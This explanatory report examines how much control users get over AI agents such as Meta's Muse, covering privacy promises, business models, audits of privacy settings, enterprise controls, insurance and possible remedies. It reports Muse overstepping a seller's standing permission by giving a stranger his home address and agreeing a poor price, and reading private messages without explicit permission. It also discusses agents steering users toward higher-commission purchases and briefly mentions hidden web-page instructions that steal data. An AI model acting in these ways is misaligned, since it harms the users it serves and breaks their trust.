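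Muse can pay through Link, a payment service from Stripe, using a card number that works only once. On eligible purchases, Link covers lost or damaged goods and offers free returns. This protection partly replaces an approval prompt, because a traveller who can return a suitcase has less need to check it before the agent pays. Meta advertises Muse as the first agent with this protection, so the company evidently expects customers to care about being able to undo a purchase.

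Meta also says that it keeps Muse conversations and the data on each user's machine out of its advertising systems. This is a real concession for a company that depends on targeted adverts, but a limited one. Fried (2026) reports in *Meta's new motto* that Meta can use people's interactions with Muse to train its models unless they turn this off. Some of Muse's protections also don't apply to people who use Meta AI through Facebook or Instagram.

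An ordinary user can easily check only the first of these promises:

| Meta's promise | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|
| Muse asks before it buys something or sends an email | Yes, by giving it an email to send |
| Muse uses only the access the user has granted | Partly, from its record of actions |
| Muse can't see passwords or card details | Not without technical skill |
| Conversations stay out of Meta's advertising systems | No |

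### A version that Meta can't read

Meta's strongest promise is for a later version, Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt everything on the user's machine with a key that only the user holds. Not even Meta could read it, which implies that Meta could read the standard version if it chose to. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta aimed to release the confidential version before the end of the year. It had apparently not come out by early December, so nobody knows yet how many people will use it.

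Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has described it as a higher standard "for those who want it", according to ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026). Users therefore have to choose it, and most people keep the default. But how Meta presents the option could matter a great deal. Most iPhone users refused tracking when refusing was free and took one tap, so a similar question on Muse's sign-up screen might persuade many people to choose the higher standard. Far fewer will do so if they have to find a setting and look after a key, especially if losing the key means losing everything the agent remembers.

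Apple and Google are working on this too. In 2024 Apple announced Private Cloud Compute, which handles some AI requests on servers designed so that Apple can't read the requests, and Google announced a similar system in November 2025. Here large developers do seem to be competing over a protection that users can't see. Apple lets outside researchers inspect the software on its servers, so customers don't have to rely entirely on Apple's word.

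Users can also keep data from the developer by running the model on their own computers. The Irish Times' *Will the world trust Zuckerberg on personalised AI* (2026) describes Muse Glimmer, a Meta model that can analyse a document without uploading it. The model needs 24 to 32 gigabytes of memory, more than the columnist's laptop had, so for now some users would have to buy a better computer to get this kind of control.

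### What went wrong

Muse's best-known failure involved Matt Robb, a seller in Toronto who had let it answer Facebook Marketplace messages without asking each time. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that Muse arranged for a buyer to collect a keyboard from Robb's building, though Robb had expected another confirmation first. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* describes what appears to be the same case, adding that Muse agreed to a poor price and gave the buyer the seller's home address. The buyer drove for half an hour and left with nothing because Muse hadn't told the seller that anyone was coming.

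David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company's review found no breach of its privacy controls. That may well be true, but it doesn't help Robb much. Robb had given Muse permission to reply to messages, which covered anything from "yes, it's still available" to a street address. To allow one and block the other, the permission would have had to depend on the content of the reply. In Robb's case a stranger turned up at the door, but Yan's participants ran into the same weakness of broad rules.

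Other failures are harder to explain as misunderstandings. Freedom of the Press Foundation cites a technology columnist's report that Muse had read private messages without explicit permission. Washenko (2026) reports in *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* that Meta suspended the feature in October after researchers accessed 6,800 shared conversations, some of which contained internal company documents. The virtual machine didn't prevent this leak because the conversations were exposed through a feature designed to share them.

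Meta does respond to public criticism. In July 2026 it released an image generator that, by default, let people make pictures from public Instagram accounts. Actors, their union and a leading talent agency objected, and Meta withdrew the feature within three days, according to *Meta pulls Muse Image AI after Hollywood privacy backlash* (Stan, 2026). The critics were famous, and their complaint was easy to understand. Muse's users have no comparable group to object for them to a training setting whose effects they can't see. That setting was still on by default in late September.

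### Ten million downloads

The app-analytics firm Sensor Tower estimates that Muse passed 10 million US downloads within 40 days, which only 11 other apps, mostly games, have done. EconoTimes gives a later estimate of 10.2 million downloads in the US and 10.9 million worldwide. Thirty percent of US users returned seven days after installing Muse, compared with an average of 19% for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. After 14 days, the figures were 23% for Muse and an average of 16% for the other three.

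Those comparisons make Muse look a little better than it is. Muse's first users were probably its most enthusiastic, whereas the keenest ChatGPT users installed the app years ago, and many of the people installing it today are only mildly curious. Muse also keeps working on a task after the user closes the app and sends a prompt when it needs approval, which reminds the user to open the app again. Some of its retention may therefore come from the same controls that developers of coding agents have been removing.

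Muse has far fewer active users than downloads. Sensor Tower put its daily audience at 2.5 million on 16 October, up 15% in a week but still a little under a quarter of all downloads. The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, which draws on Meta's internal data, reports that more than three million people gave Muse an instruction at least once a week and more than four million used it in some way. Some of those who gave no instructions may only have looked at what the agent had done for them.

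Meta paid heavily for this audience. Sensor Tower estimates that ads for Muse accounted for 23% of Meta's advertising spending in September and 39% in the first part of October. A small company with a more careful agent couldn't afford that much advertising, and it wouldn't have Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. But advertising explains why people downloaded Muse better than it explains why they returned two weeks later.

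Muse kept growing despite the publicity about the keyboard, but we can't tell from Sensor Tower's figures how much faster it would have grown without the bad press. We also can't tell whether the exposed conversations put people off, because news of them came after Sensor Tower's count.

### Who downloads Muse?

Surveys suggest that most people wouldn't want what Muse offers. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) cites a *Vogue* Business survey in which only 31% of respondents would let an AI agent shop for them, even if it understood their taste. In the same survey, 72% said they would not share card details and 40% would not share their location. The survey covered fashion and beauty shopping, and its respondents may not represent the general public. Meta also has to overcome its record, which includes a $5 billion penalty from the Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

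Low trust is compatible with Muse's ten million US downloads, which equal only about 4% of American adults. If the *Vogue* Business figure held for the whole country, the 28% who didn't rule out sharing their card details would be about 75 million people, seven times as many as have downloaded the app. Muse could therefore grow for a long time without persuading anyone who distrusts it.

For the same reason, Meta can't learn much from Muse's users about how the rest of the country values control. Patrick Wardle, who specialises in the security of Apple devices, advised people not to install Muse because malicious software could exploit the access it needs. Anyone who took that advice is missing from the retention figures. This also skews the comparison with ChatGPT, whose users include some people who will try a chatbot but would never let software into their inbox.

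Muse's users may also have decided the exchange was worth it. ABC News describes people who used Muse to cancel forgotten subscriptions, return products and negotiate a cheaper internet bill. Bisaha (2026) points out in *AI agents can save you money* that getting the most from such an agent means giving up more privacy. If Muse cuts an internet bill by $20 a month, the user sees the saving on the next bill but may never learn of any harm from sharing the data. A more cautious rival would have to match that saving before its better privacy attracted users.

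It is therefore hard to tell how much Meta's privacy promises helped. Every version of Muse included them, and Meta has published no experiment that randomly varied which customers saw them. The better evidence is how much Meta was willing to spend. It built a separate machine for every user and gave up some valuable advertising data, which suggests it expected reassurance to make a difference. SiliconANGLE's *Meta debuts its ‘secure by design’ personal AI agent Muse* (2026) describes the launch as a bet that people will adopt agents more readily if the agents are simple and trustworthy. But Meta left training switched on by default, so it seems to have judged that most people would not be cautious enough to find the setting and turn it off.

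### How free agents make money

Muse is free for most users, with plans at $20 and $100 a month for heavier use. Meta expects the free version to account for most usage, and Zuckerberg told customers that "over time we will profit by taking a small fee from transactions", as Fried reports. Agents cost more to run than chatbots, and PYMNTS's *Is Muse Really the Answer to Meta’s AI Woes?* (2026) notes that few companies have tested whether merchant commissions can cover the cost.

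If, hypothetically, a free user costs Meta $2 a month and Meta takes 2% of each purchase, that user would have to spend $100 a month through Muse to cover the cost. If only a third of users let it buy anything, those users would have to spend $300 each. OpenAI has already closed Instant Checkout, its feature for buying things inside ChatGPT, even though it had signed up merchants. If Muse's fees also disappoint, Meta will have detailed information about users from the agent and a very successful advertising business. Keeping its promise to separate the two would then mean giving up a lot of potential revenue.

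OpenAI has gone further towards advertising. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit et al., 2026) describes how adverts work in ChatGPT. OpenAI states that advertisers receive neither conversations nor memories, but advertisers can add a script to their own websites that sends OpenAI data on which pages people view and what they buy. Observations of Chrome on Android phones suggest that OpenAI could link those purchases to a person's ChatGPT account.

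The other large developers have made different choices. Microsoft has added a checkout and agents that represent particular brands to its Copilot assistant. *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* (Rijo, 2026) lists these among the ways advertising is entering AI products. Anthropic relies on subscriptions and business customers. Apple makes most of its money from devices, so it has less need to profit from what an assistant learns. In 2024, the social network X began training AI on people's posts and their conversations with Grok, xAI's assistant, unless they objected.

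Prices differ much less. Muse's $20 plan costs the same as OpenAI's and Anthropic's standard subscriptions did when they launched in 2023, and all three companies also offer a free version. None of these developers charges ordinary users a separate monthly fee for privacy, perhaps because they know how few would pay it. A company that charged for privacy would also be admitting that its other users get less of it.

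The products don't yet differ clearly in when they ask for approval either. Kochar and colleagues describe both Muse and OpenAI's Dots as capable of researching and booking a flight without supervision, though Meta says Muse will check with the user before it pays. Anthropic has been moving its Claude apps towards automated review. To compare the products, a shopper would need to know which actions the agent asks about, whether a standing permission stops it from asking, and what it does if nobody answers. Robb found out how Muse handles standing permissions only after it had arranged the pickup.

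### What 30 AI products let users turn off

Kochar and colleagues have made the broadest comparison of settings so far. In October 2026 they went through the privacy policies, help pages and developer documentation of 30 AI assistants and agent platforms from 18 companies. They used an AI model to find candidate pages, then reviewed the pages themselves. They counted 788 settings and actions that let someone stop or limit something a product does.

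A large number of settings doesn't mean that the most useful ones are there:

| What users can refuse | Products that document a way to refuse it |
|---|---|
| Sale or sharing of their data for advertising | 14 of 29 |
| Use of their data for analytics or product improvement | 7 of 29 |
| Reading of their data by company staff or contractors | 6 of 30 |

The first row may overstate the problem, because a product that never shares data for advertising doesn't need a way to refuse but would still count among the 15 without one. Even so, a customer who reads the documentation can't easily tell a company that doesn't share data from one that does and offers no way to refuse. The audit also covers only what companies say about their settings, and a documented setting may not work.

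The poor documentation of defaults is harder to excuse. Only 40% of the settings and actions came with a statement of what happens if the user does nothing, and the share was 19% for refusals that people have to request from the company. Most people never change a default, so they are affected most by what these missing statements would describe. Competition can't do much to improve defaults that even a team of researchers couldn't identify from the documentation.

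The names of private chat modes can also mislead users. Perplexity keeps "incognito" conversations for 24 hours, Google's Gemini keeps "temporary" ones for 72 hours, and Claude keeps incognito chats for 30 days. Someone who picked Claude because of Anthropic's reputation for caution would get the longest storage of the three. Developers can have legitimate reasons to keep data for a while, such as detecting abuse, but few people would guess that an "incognito" chat is stored for a month. Gemini users can also stop Google from saving their activity, but sending feedback after that still shares the last 24 hours of their chats.

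Many of these uses of data do nothing for the person asking. Kochar and colleagues built a medical assistant that answered a patient's question about blood pressure and also sent the conversation to an analytics log, a training dataset and an advertising platform. The patient got the same answer with all three switched off. The researchers designed the assistant to make this point, and a developer would reply that training on today's conversations improves next year's model. But the demonstration does separate the data use a task needs from the other uses that sign-up screens tend to combine with it. A traveller who hides their inbox gets a worse agent, but refusing to let the inbox train a model doesn't make the agent any worse for this trip.

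The people who did the audit believe that companies should collect only the data a task needs, and one of them has helped draft a standard signal for refusing data sharing. Their judgement of which controls should exist reflects that view, but the counts don't depend on it.

### Assistants sold on privacy

A few companies sell privacy as the main reason to choose an AI assistant. Proton, the Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched Lumo in July 2025 and stores users' conversations in a form Proton can't read. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, removes the user's IP address before passing questions to other companies' models. Moxie Marlinspike, who created the encryption that Signal and WhatsApp use, launched Confer in January 2026. It encrypts each question on the user's device and answers it inside a sealed environment on the server.

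Proton, DuckDuckGo and Confer don't seem to have large audiences for their assistants. Kochar and colleagues began their audit with lists of the largest technology companies and most valuable AI companies. To cover the most popular chatbots, they then added every company they had missed from the research firm Comscore's US desktop ranking for March 2026. They added only xAI and DeepSeek. None of the three was on the original lists, so they evidently weren't in the ranking either. The ranking doesn't count phone use, but the result fits DuckDuckGo's small share of web searches and suggests that privacy alone has not made an assistant popular.

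Confer's technology may reach far more people than Confer has. Marlinspike has announced that it will become part of Meta AI, according to AI Productivity's *Signal Creator Moxie Marlinspike Will Bring Encrypted AI Chat to Meta*. WhatsApp's encryption spread in a similar way, because a company with an enormous audience adopted it and hardly anyone had to switch apps. Someone building private AI may find it more realistic to persuade one large developer than millions of its customers. That developer then decides which of its products get the protection and whether it is on by default.

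Privacy is also harder to protect with agents than with chatbots. A question about a rash can stay encrypted from the phone to the server and back, but an agent that books a flight has to share the traveller's name. In Kochar and colleagues' travel-booking example, the user's name and dates reach a travel agent, a hotel agent and a booking system. Even an assistant that prevents its own developer from reading the request could still spread the traveller's details across three other companies.

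### Will agents serve the companies that own them?

Sayash Kapoor, Noam Kolt and Seth Lazar argue in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* that consumer agents will by default serve the platforms that build them. A platform here is a company that stands between people and the things they want, as Amazon does with shopping. They distinguish representatives, such as lawyers, who act for one side, from go-betweens, who deal with both. Today's platforms are go-betweens that take a share and set the terms for everyone else. A platform's own agent could do this more thoroughly, because the user would no longer look at the alternatives.

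Their reasons for expecting this outcome are mostly commercial. Platforms have a head start in users and data, and they want a return on the billions they have spent on AI. They are also under pressure to compete, because another company's agent could take their customers and, once it had learned those customers' habits, keep them.

Events since the paper came out in 2025 support part of this. Meta had the audience and the advertising budget, and Muse can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, which a newcomer without Instagram would struggle to match. But Muse also has features that Kapoor and colleagues associate with agent advocates, the kind of agent they prefer. They suggest that an advocate could run on the user's hardware or in an encrypted private cloud, and Meta has promised roughly the second with Muse's confidential version.

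No company has this market to itself. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major model announcements in the week before Muse appeared. Sataua counts Amazon, Walmart, Disney and Uber among the companies with their own AI shoppers. Any of these companies could advertise a rival's disloyalty to its users, and several have the money to do it. A company that wanted to favour its own interests would also have to do so while still trying to win customers.

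Kapoor and colleagues anticipated much of this. They expect challengers such as OpenAI to become platforms themselves. More competition would then mean more companies trying to stand between buyer and seller. Their paper is less convincing on how much that would hurt people who can switch. Users could still be better off with ten self-interested intermediaries than with one, provided that someone can tell which of them is taking the most.

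For a traveller booking through Muse, the rate of Meta's transaction fee matters less than whether it varies between hotels. Suppose every hotel pays Meta 2%. If Muse picks a $240 room over a better $190 one, Meta earns an extra dollar but risks losing a customer, who has paid $50 more for a worse room. Now suppose the hotel with the $240 room offers 10% while the other still pays 2%. Meta would earn $24 from the worse room and $3.80 from the better one, so the wrong choice would bring in about $20 extra instead of $1. Zuckerberg's remark about a small fee doesn't settle whether all merchants would pay the same rate.

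Even a flat fee gives a developer a reason to favor purchases, because it earns nothing when its agent advises someone not to buy. But Muse currently helps people cancel subscriptions and haggle over bills, neither of which obviously earns Meta a commission. That may be a good sign, or Meta may be offering this help only while it is still attracting customers, as in Klemperer's model of markets where people later find it hard to leave.

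Merchants also affect how loyal an agent can be to its user. Amazon has blocked Muse from its website, telling visitors that "unauthorized AI" breaks its terms, while PayPal, Shopify, Stripe and Ticketmaster have allowed it. A traveller who asks Muse for the cheapest suitcase will therefore not hear about the ones on Amazon, however honest Muse is. Kapoor and colleagues want regulators to stop platforms from blocking agents, and were thinking of small, independent agents facing companies like Meta. Amazon's ability to block Meta's own agent suggests that a small developer would have little bargaining power.

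They accept that a company that starts out loyal to its users may not stay loyal. They would prefer agents that small companies can build on openly available models, so that no single owner can end that loyalty. But a small developer that refuses both adverts and commissions has to charge its customers to cover the computing, while Meta offers Muse for free.

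## Do business customers buy more control than consumers?

A small developer that refuses adverts and commissions needs customers who will pay, and companies are used to paying for software that households get free. Business customers do get more control over agents than consumers, mostly over what happens to their data and what their staff can let an agent do. But that control belongs to the employer, and an employee may have less say over an agent at work than at home.

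### Why a company may value control more

Suppose the traveller from Denver books through an agent that their employer pays for. If the agent sends one client's prices to another, the first client may sue the employer, which gives the employer a reason to consider harm to others. Consumers rarely have to pay damages for exposing a friend's messages, so they can ignore that harm when they connect an inbox.

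A company can also spread the cost of checking a product over many users. If a lawyer charges $300 an hour and needs ten hours to review a developer's terms, the review costs $3,000, or 60 cents per employee at a company of 5,000. A consumer would have to spend the same ten hours on a single account. The company can then push for better terms, because 5,000 accounts at $30 a month would bring the developer $1.8 million a year.

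Large customers can ask for proof as well. OpenAI tells business customers that it has completed a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside firm examines a company's security and confidentiality controls. The audit helps verify promises that no user could check alone, but it doesn't test whether an agent recommends the best hotel.

The same company has a reason to dislike approval prompts, because it pays for the time employees spend on them. If 500 employees each read 100 prompts a day, at the 17 cents per prompt in the earlier example, the prompts would cost the company about $8,500 a day.

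### What business plans add

Business and consumer plans differ most clearly on the use of customer data for training. GitHub announced in *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) that from 24 April it would train AI models on what individual users type into Copilot, its coding assistant, and on what Copilot returns, unless they opt out. The change does not apply to Copilot's Business and Enterprise plans, whose customers have separate data protection agreements.

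Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* promises not to train on business customers' conversations by default. Since October 2025, Anthropic has been able to train on consumers' chats if they allow it. OpenAI also promises not to train on business data by default, but Privacy International found that training is on by default for OpenAI's ordinary users. Anthropic's promise has an exception for feedback. If an employee clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic receives the whole conversation and may keep it for up to five years and use it for training. The employer can switch those buttons off for everyone.

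Companies on the largest plans can also decide how long the developer keeps their data. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company removes a consumer's deleted chats from its storage within 30 days, but may keep de-identified data for up to five years if the user has allowed training. Anthropic lets customers on its Enterprise plan set retention periods themselves. OpenAI offers this on ChatGPT Enterprise but doesn't list it for the smaller ChatGPT Business plan. A ten-person firm may therefore get the promise about training but not be able to choose how long its data is kept.

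Administrators can restrict what agents do across a whole company. In Claude Code they can forbid particular commands or block particular models. Since September, according to Anthropic's change log, they have also been able to approve exact model versions, so that a new release stays blocked until someone adds it to the list. Anthropic's *Security and compliance* also lists audit logs and a tool for retrieving compliance records as features for organisations.

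| | Individual plans | Business plans |
|---|---|---|
| **Training on conversations** | Claude: if the user allows it. Copilot: unless the user opts out | Claude, ChatGPT and Copilot: not by default |
| **Retention** | Claude: up to 30 days after deletion, or up to five years for training data | Claude Enterprise and ChatGPT Enterprise: the customer sets the period |
| **Permissions** | The user sets them | Administrators can set limits for everyone |
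| **Records** | The user's own chat history | Audit logs and exports for the organisation |
| **Automated review in Claude Code** | Default since 14 August 2026 | Default since 14 August on Team and 28 September on Enterprise |

### Why Enterprise customers got the new default later

In August, Anthropic kept automated review optional for Enterprise customers and for companies that use Claude through its API or a cloud provider, to give their administrators time to assess the change. A company with thousands of programmers may first have to test the system, rewrite its security policy and decide which actions still need human review.

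The delay may have had other causes too. Anthropic was still charging these customers for the classifier's work and had to arrange the change with its cloud partners.

There is little sign that businesses in general wanted closer supervision. The Team plan, which is also for organisations, switched in August along with the consumer plans, and the exception for Enterprise lasted about six weeks. Businesses had also received automated review early. Anthropic released it to Team customers in March, with Enterprise due to follow within days, while Anthropic's *What's new* dates its arrival on the individual Pro plan to May.

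Enterprise customers could still refuse the change. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, administrators can turn off automated review for the whole organisation. Programmers at organisations with the US health-privacy configuration start in manual mode but can switch to automated review unless an administrator has disabled it. Anthropic also promised to email Enterprise administrators before changing the default in its other Claude apps.

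### What buyers ask for

Some buyers base rules on these differences. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* approves Copilot for the university's code only through Business or Enterprise licences that the university manages. Staff may use a personal plan only if they have turned training off and obtained written approval in advance. Few consumers read the terms and rule out a product because of them, as the university did. One university's policy can't show how common such rules are, and this one concerns data and doesn't address how often an agent must ask before it acts.

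*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that wanted fewer permission prompts but firm limits. The evidence is weak because Anthropic published it and picked the customers. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers hated approving every action, but security and legal concerns ruled out skipping permissions altogether. One engineer had started building an alternative that would approve the routine 90% of actions and send the sensitive ones to a person.

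Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, gave Claude Code to all 550 of its employees. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineers, said it would be "very dangerous" to let everyone build their own workflows without records of what the agents did. He also set up automated review so that it can't approve messages to other people. Under a similar rule, Muse would have had to check with Matt Robb before giving his address to a stranger.

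These accounts suggest that companies look for hard limits and good records, and are happy to automate the rest. It is harder to say how much extra they would pay for a control such as an audit log, because enterprise plans, even large contracts, bundle control with other features.

### What insurers are doing

Insurance could give companies a stronger financial reason to control their agents. Until recently, ordinary business policies covered many AI losses by default because their wording didn't mention AI. This began to change in January 2026, when the organisation that drafts standard US liability forms introduced optional exclusions for generative AI (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. A narrower one removes only the last of these.

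An insurance exclusion makes prevention more valuable to the company. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $500,000 claim, and a better permission system would halve that chance. The system would save the company an average of $50 a year if insurance covers all but the first $10,000 of a claim, and $2,500 a year if the company has no coverage. The difference would be smaller in practice because insurers often raise premiums after a claim, but many more controls would still be worth buying without coverage.

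The new forms do not reward careful companies, though. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes them as excluding harm from generative AI, with no exception for a company that supervised it well. The exclusions also make no difference to many of the mistakes that agents are likely to make. Booking a flight from the wrong airport, for example, injures nobody and damages no property, so a general liability policy would not normally pay for it even without the exclusion.

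Insurers haven't settled on an approach either. Jergler quotes a lawyer, Alana McMullin, who has seen more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the exclusions. But *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that the market is split and that most insurers' policies still don't mention AI. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) quotes John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warning that broad exclusions could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

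Some firms want to tie insurance directly to control. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) describes Harbor, a start-up that has raised $10 million to monitor a company's agents, block bad actions and insure the remaining risk. If that works, customers could pay less for insurance when a developer's agents keep good records and obey limits. So far this is only the seller's plan, and nobody knows whether the premiums will cover the claims.

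Insurers also worry about flaws that one company's permissions can't fix. Lyons describes a faulty AI system on a production line that approves thousands of defective products before anyone notices. A flaw in a widely used agent could likewise lead hundreds of companies to file the same claim at once. Insurers would then care more about how the developer tests its models than about how each customer sets its permissions.

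### The employer's control and the employee's

Consumers usually pay for the agents they use themselves. At work, the employer pays for an agent that employees use, and the employer's control over it can reduce theirs.

Suppose the traveller asks the company's agent to fit a hospital appointment around the Chicago trip. On a business plan, Anthropic won't train on that request by default. But Anthropic tells users on these plans that their organisation's main account holder can request exports that may include their conversations, uploaded files and usage patterns. The employer could therefore learn about the appointment, and the traveller would probably rather keep it from the employer than from Anthropic.

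The employer can also remove the traveller's access to the agent, and it manages all the data in the account. If the traveller changes jobs, their seat preference and the client's address both stay in the employer's account. That is fair for the client's address, but the traveller has to tell the next agent their seat preference again.

Employers and employees share control over actions more evenly. An employer can make automated review the default mode, as Garner Health did, but programmers can still switch a session to manual approval. They can't switch to automated review if the employer bans it. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* explains that companies can stop employees from editing some of these rules. Since 31 October, settings that administrators send through Anthropic have also applied without employees' approval.

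These limits, such as an employer's ban on the most destructive commands, can help employees, who may get the blame when an agent deletes something important. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, still checks each action by hand when working on critical systems. "Ultimately, you're still responsible for what happens," Kunsman told Vorwerck.

Developers, however, earn their money from whoever signs the contract. An administrator will pay to be able to export conversations but has little reason to pay for employees to be able to keep them private. Competition for business customers could produce agents with excellent controls but give users few of them. Employees can resist by using personal accounts, but rules like Washington State University's limit that.

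### Do business protections reach consumers?

Some business customers do buy more control than consumers. OpenAI first offered Lockdown Mode to organisations. The feature restricts ChatGPT's access to outside resources, which makes it harder for malicious instructions hidden in a web page to steal data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* announced a plan to bring it to consumers within months. The company did so in June 2026, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* reports that even free accounts could use it.

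Consumers have to turn Lockdown Mode on, and OpenAI says it is "not intended for everyone". Probably few people will use it, since it removes useful features. But someone with a stalker or a confidential source can now get a protection that OpenAI built for organisations, without negotiating a contract.

GitHub, by contrast, chose to start training on individual Copilot users' data unless they opt out, even if they pay for Pro or Pro+. Its terms already kept business customers' data out of training, and it could have offered the same default to everyone. It did honour the choices of individuals who had previously refused to let it use their data for product improvement.

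The difference in what the companies give up probably explains much of this. Once OpenAI had built Lockdown Mode, offering it to another user cost little, but GitHub loses data it wants with each Copilot user it leaves out of training. GitHub may also benefit from keeping its plans different, because an employer worried about training has a reason to buy Business licences.

Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* recommends using the data protections that corporate customers already get as a model for protecting everyone. This proposal is more credible because developers already run the same agents for business customers without training on their conversations. A developer could reasonably object that companies pay for their plans, while free users contribute data instead of money. That objection is weaker for Copilot Pro, whose users pay but still have their data used by default.

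## What could make user control pay?

Developers already sell business customers protections that most consumers don't get, and few consumers would pay extra for them. Governments can't make people care more about control, but they can make it easier to see, compare and use, or make ignoring it more expensive for developers. Lawmakers and companies have tried versions of most of these remedies for websites, phones or banks, with mixed results.

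| Remedy | Problem it addresses | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Labels, certificates and disclosure | Users can't see what they are getting | Apple's privacy labels |
| Preference signals | Refusing takes too much effort | Global Privacy Control |
| Portable memory and open protocols | Leaving costs too much | Mobile numbers and open banking |
| Loyalty duties, liability and rules on defaults | Ignoring users' wishes is profitable | Professional duties and product liability |

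### Labels that buyers can believe

In the experiment by Erlei and colleagues, shoppers who bid for a privacy label knew it was perfectly reliable, which real labels are not. Since December 2020, Apple has required apps in its store to list the data they collect, but developers fill in these labels themselves.

The economists Bo Bian, Xinchen Ma and Huan Tang compared iPhone apps that had privacy labels with the Android versions of the same apps, which had none. After the label appeared, an iPhone app's weekly downloads fell by an average of 14% relative to its Android version. The drop was larger for apps that collected more data and for those with close substitutes. That is a strong reaction to free information, though other changes on iPhones at the time may explain some of the drop.

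Konrad Kollnig and colleagues compared the labels of 1,759 apps with what the apps did. Of these apps, 22% were labeled as collecting no data. About 80% of that group contained tracking software, and 69% contacted a known tracking company as soon as someone opened them. Apple exempts some kinds of collection, so not every mismatch broke its rules. But if buyers punish developers for honest labels and nobody checks for dishonest ones, labels can make Akerlof's lemons problem worse.

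Paying an outside certifier doesn't necessarily solve this. Benjamin Edelman found that websites carrying a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Dubious sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's standards were loose enough for them to qualify. A useful certificate for agents would require tests that some developers fail. A certifier could make the thousand test bookings that no traveller can make alone, and repeat them whenever the developer changed the model.

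Disclosing conflicts of interest is cheaper than testing for them. Genasci Smith and colleagues want developers to reveal referral fees and revenue-sharing deals, but they don't think this is enough. Disclosure helps people who have the time and skill to assess it and an alternative to switch to, but it doesn't show them the options the agent left out.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also backfire. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, people guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more if the guess was high. When these advisers had to disclose their incentive, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised didn't discount the advice enough. Travellers could make the same mistake with an agent that discloses its commissions. They would benefit more from seeing the $240 room the agent picked beside the $190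 one it passed over, with the commission on each.

### Refusing once instead of every time

A preference signal lets a user refuse something once and have software repeat the refusal. Kochar and colleagues describe two earlier attempts on the web, the Platform for Privacy Preferences and Do Not Track. Both failed because nothing forced websites to respect them.

Global Privacy Control is a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. California law requires companies to honour it, and attorneys general in California, Colorado and Connecticut have brought enforcement cases. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a California case that partly concerned the signal. From 2027 California will also require browsers to include the signal. Kochar and colleagues describe compliance as improving steadily but slowly.

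A browser can attach the signal to every request it sends. Agents make the job harder because they may pass the traveller's details along a chain of other agents the traveller has never heard of. The main protocols for this traffic are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to each other. Kochar and colleagues found no field for privacy preferences in either protocol, so they put the signal in a general-purpose field instead and built eight prototypes, several of which used it.

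In one prototype, a user asked for a five-day itinerary for Japan. The system normally saved the trip to the user's profile and logged the conversation, but with the signal it produced the same itinerary without doing either. Another prototype booked a weekend trip and by default took four of its six actions without the user's approval. Once the user's preferences applied, the agent had to ask before doing anything the user hadn't explicitly allowed, and it did not act if nobody answered.

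In a third prototype, an agent researched a phone across eight technology publishers, and those that honoured the signal stopped logging its requests. But the company running the agent's model still recorded which publishers it had contacted, in what order and with what questions. The method's main weakness is that a signal sent to outsiders does little to restrain the developer, which usually knows the most about the user. The prototypes also can't show how many companies would obey the signal without a legal duty, and the history of Do Not Track suggests that few would.

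Outside companies could also help enforce a user's limits on an agent's actions. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that an agent currently logs in with the user's details, so a bank or airline can't tell when it exceeds its instructions. A temporary credential could record what the user had authorised, such as one flight under $250, and the airline could refuse anything else. The user could also cancel the credential without changing a password.

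### Taking an agent's memory elsewhere

Phone companies used to benefit because customers who left lost their number. Sean Lyons studied what happened between 1999 and 2004 when countries let people keep their mobile numbers after switching. Prices fell and more people switched where the transfer took five days or less, but he found neither effect where it took longer. An agent's memory is harder to move than a phone number, so a right to export it could easily change little in practice.

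An agent's notes can leave out facts, so a portability rule should cover the original history as well as the agent's summary. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to move data they have provided, but regulators' guidance excludes what a company has inferred from it. A traveller switching agents could take a client's address, but might have to leave behind the old agent's conclusions about which hotels the traveller likes.

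Open banking comes closer to what an agent would need, because it lets customers give another company continuing access to their accounts. The UK required its nine largest banks to offer this from 2018, and it reached ten million users only in 2024. Tania Babina and colleagues studied open banking policies across countries and found that they encouraged investment in new financial firms. In their model, though, when lenders use shared data to decide who gets credit, people who keep theirs private can pay more, because lenders take the refusal as a bad sign. The developer of a new agent might likewise charge more to customers who won't import all of their old agent's memory.

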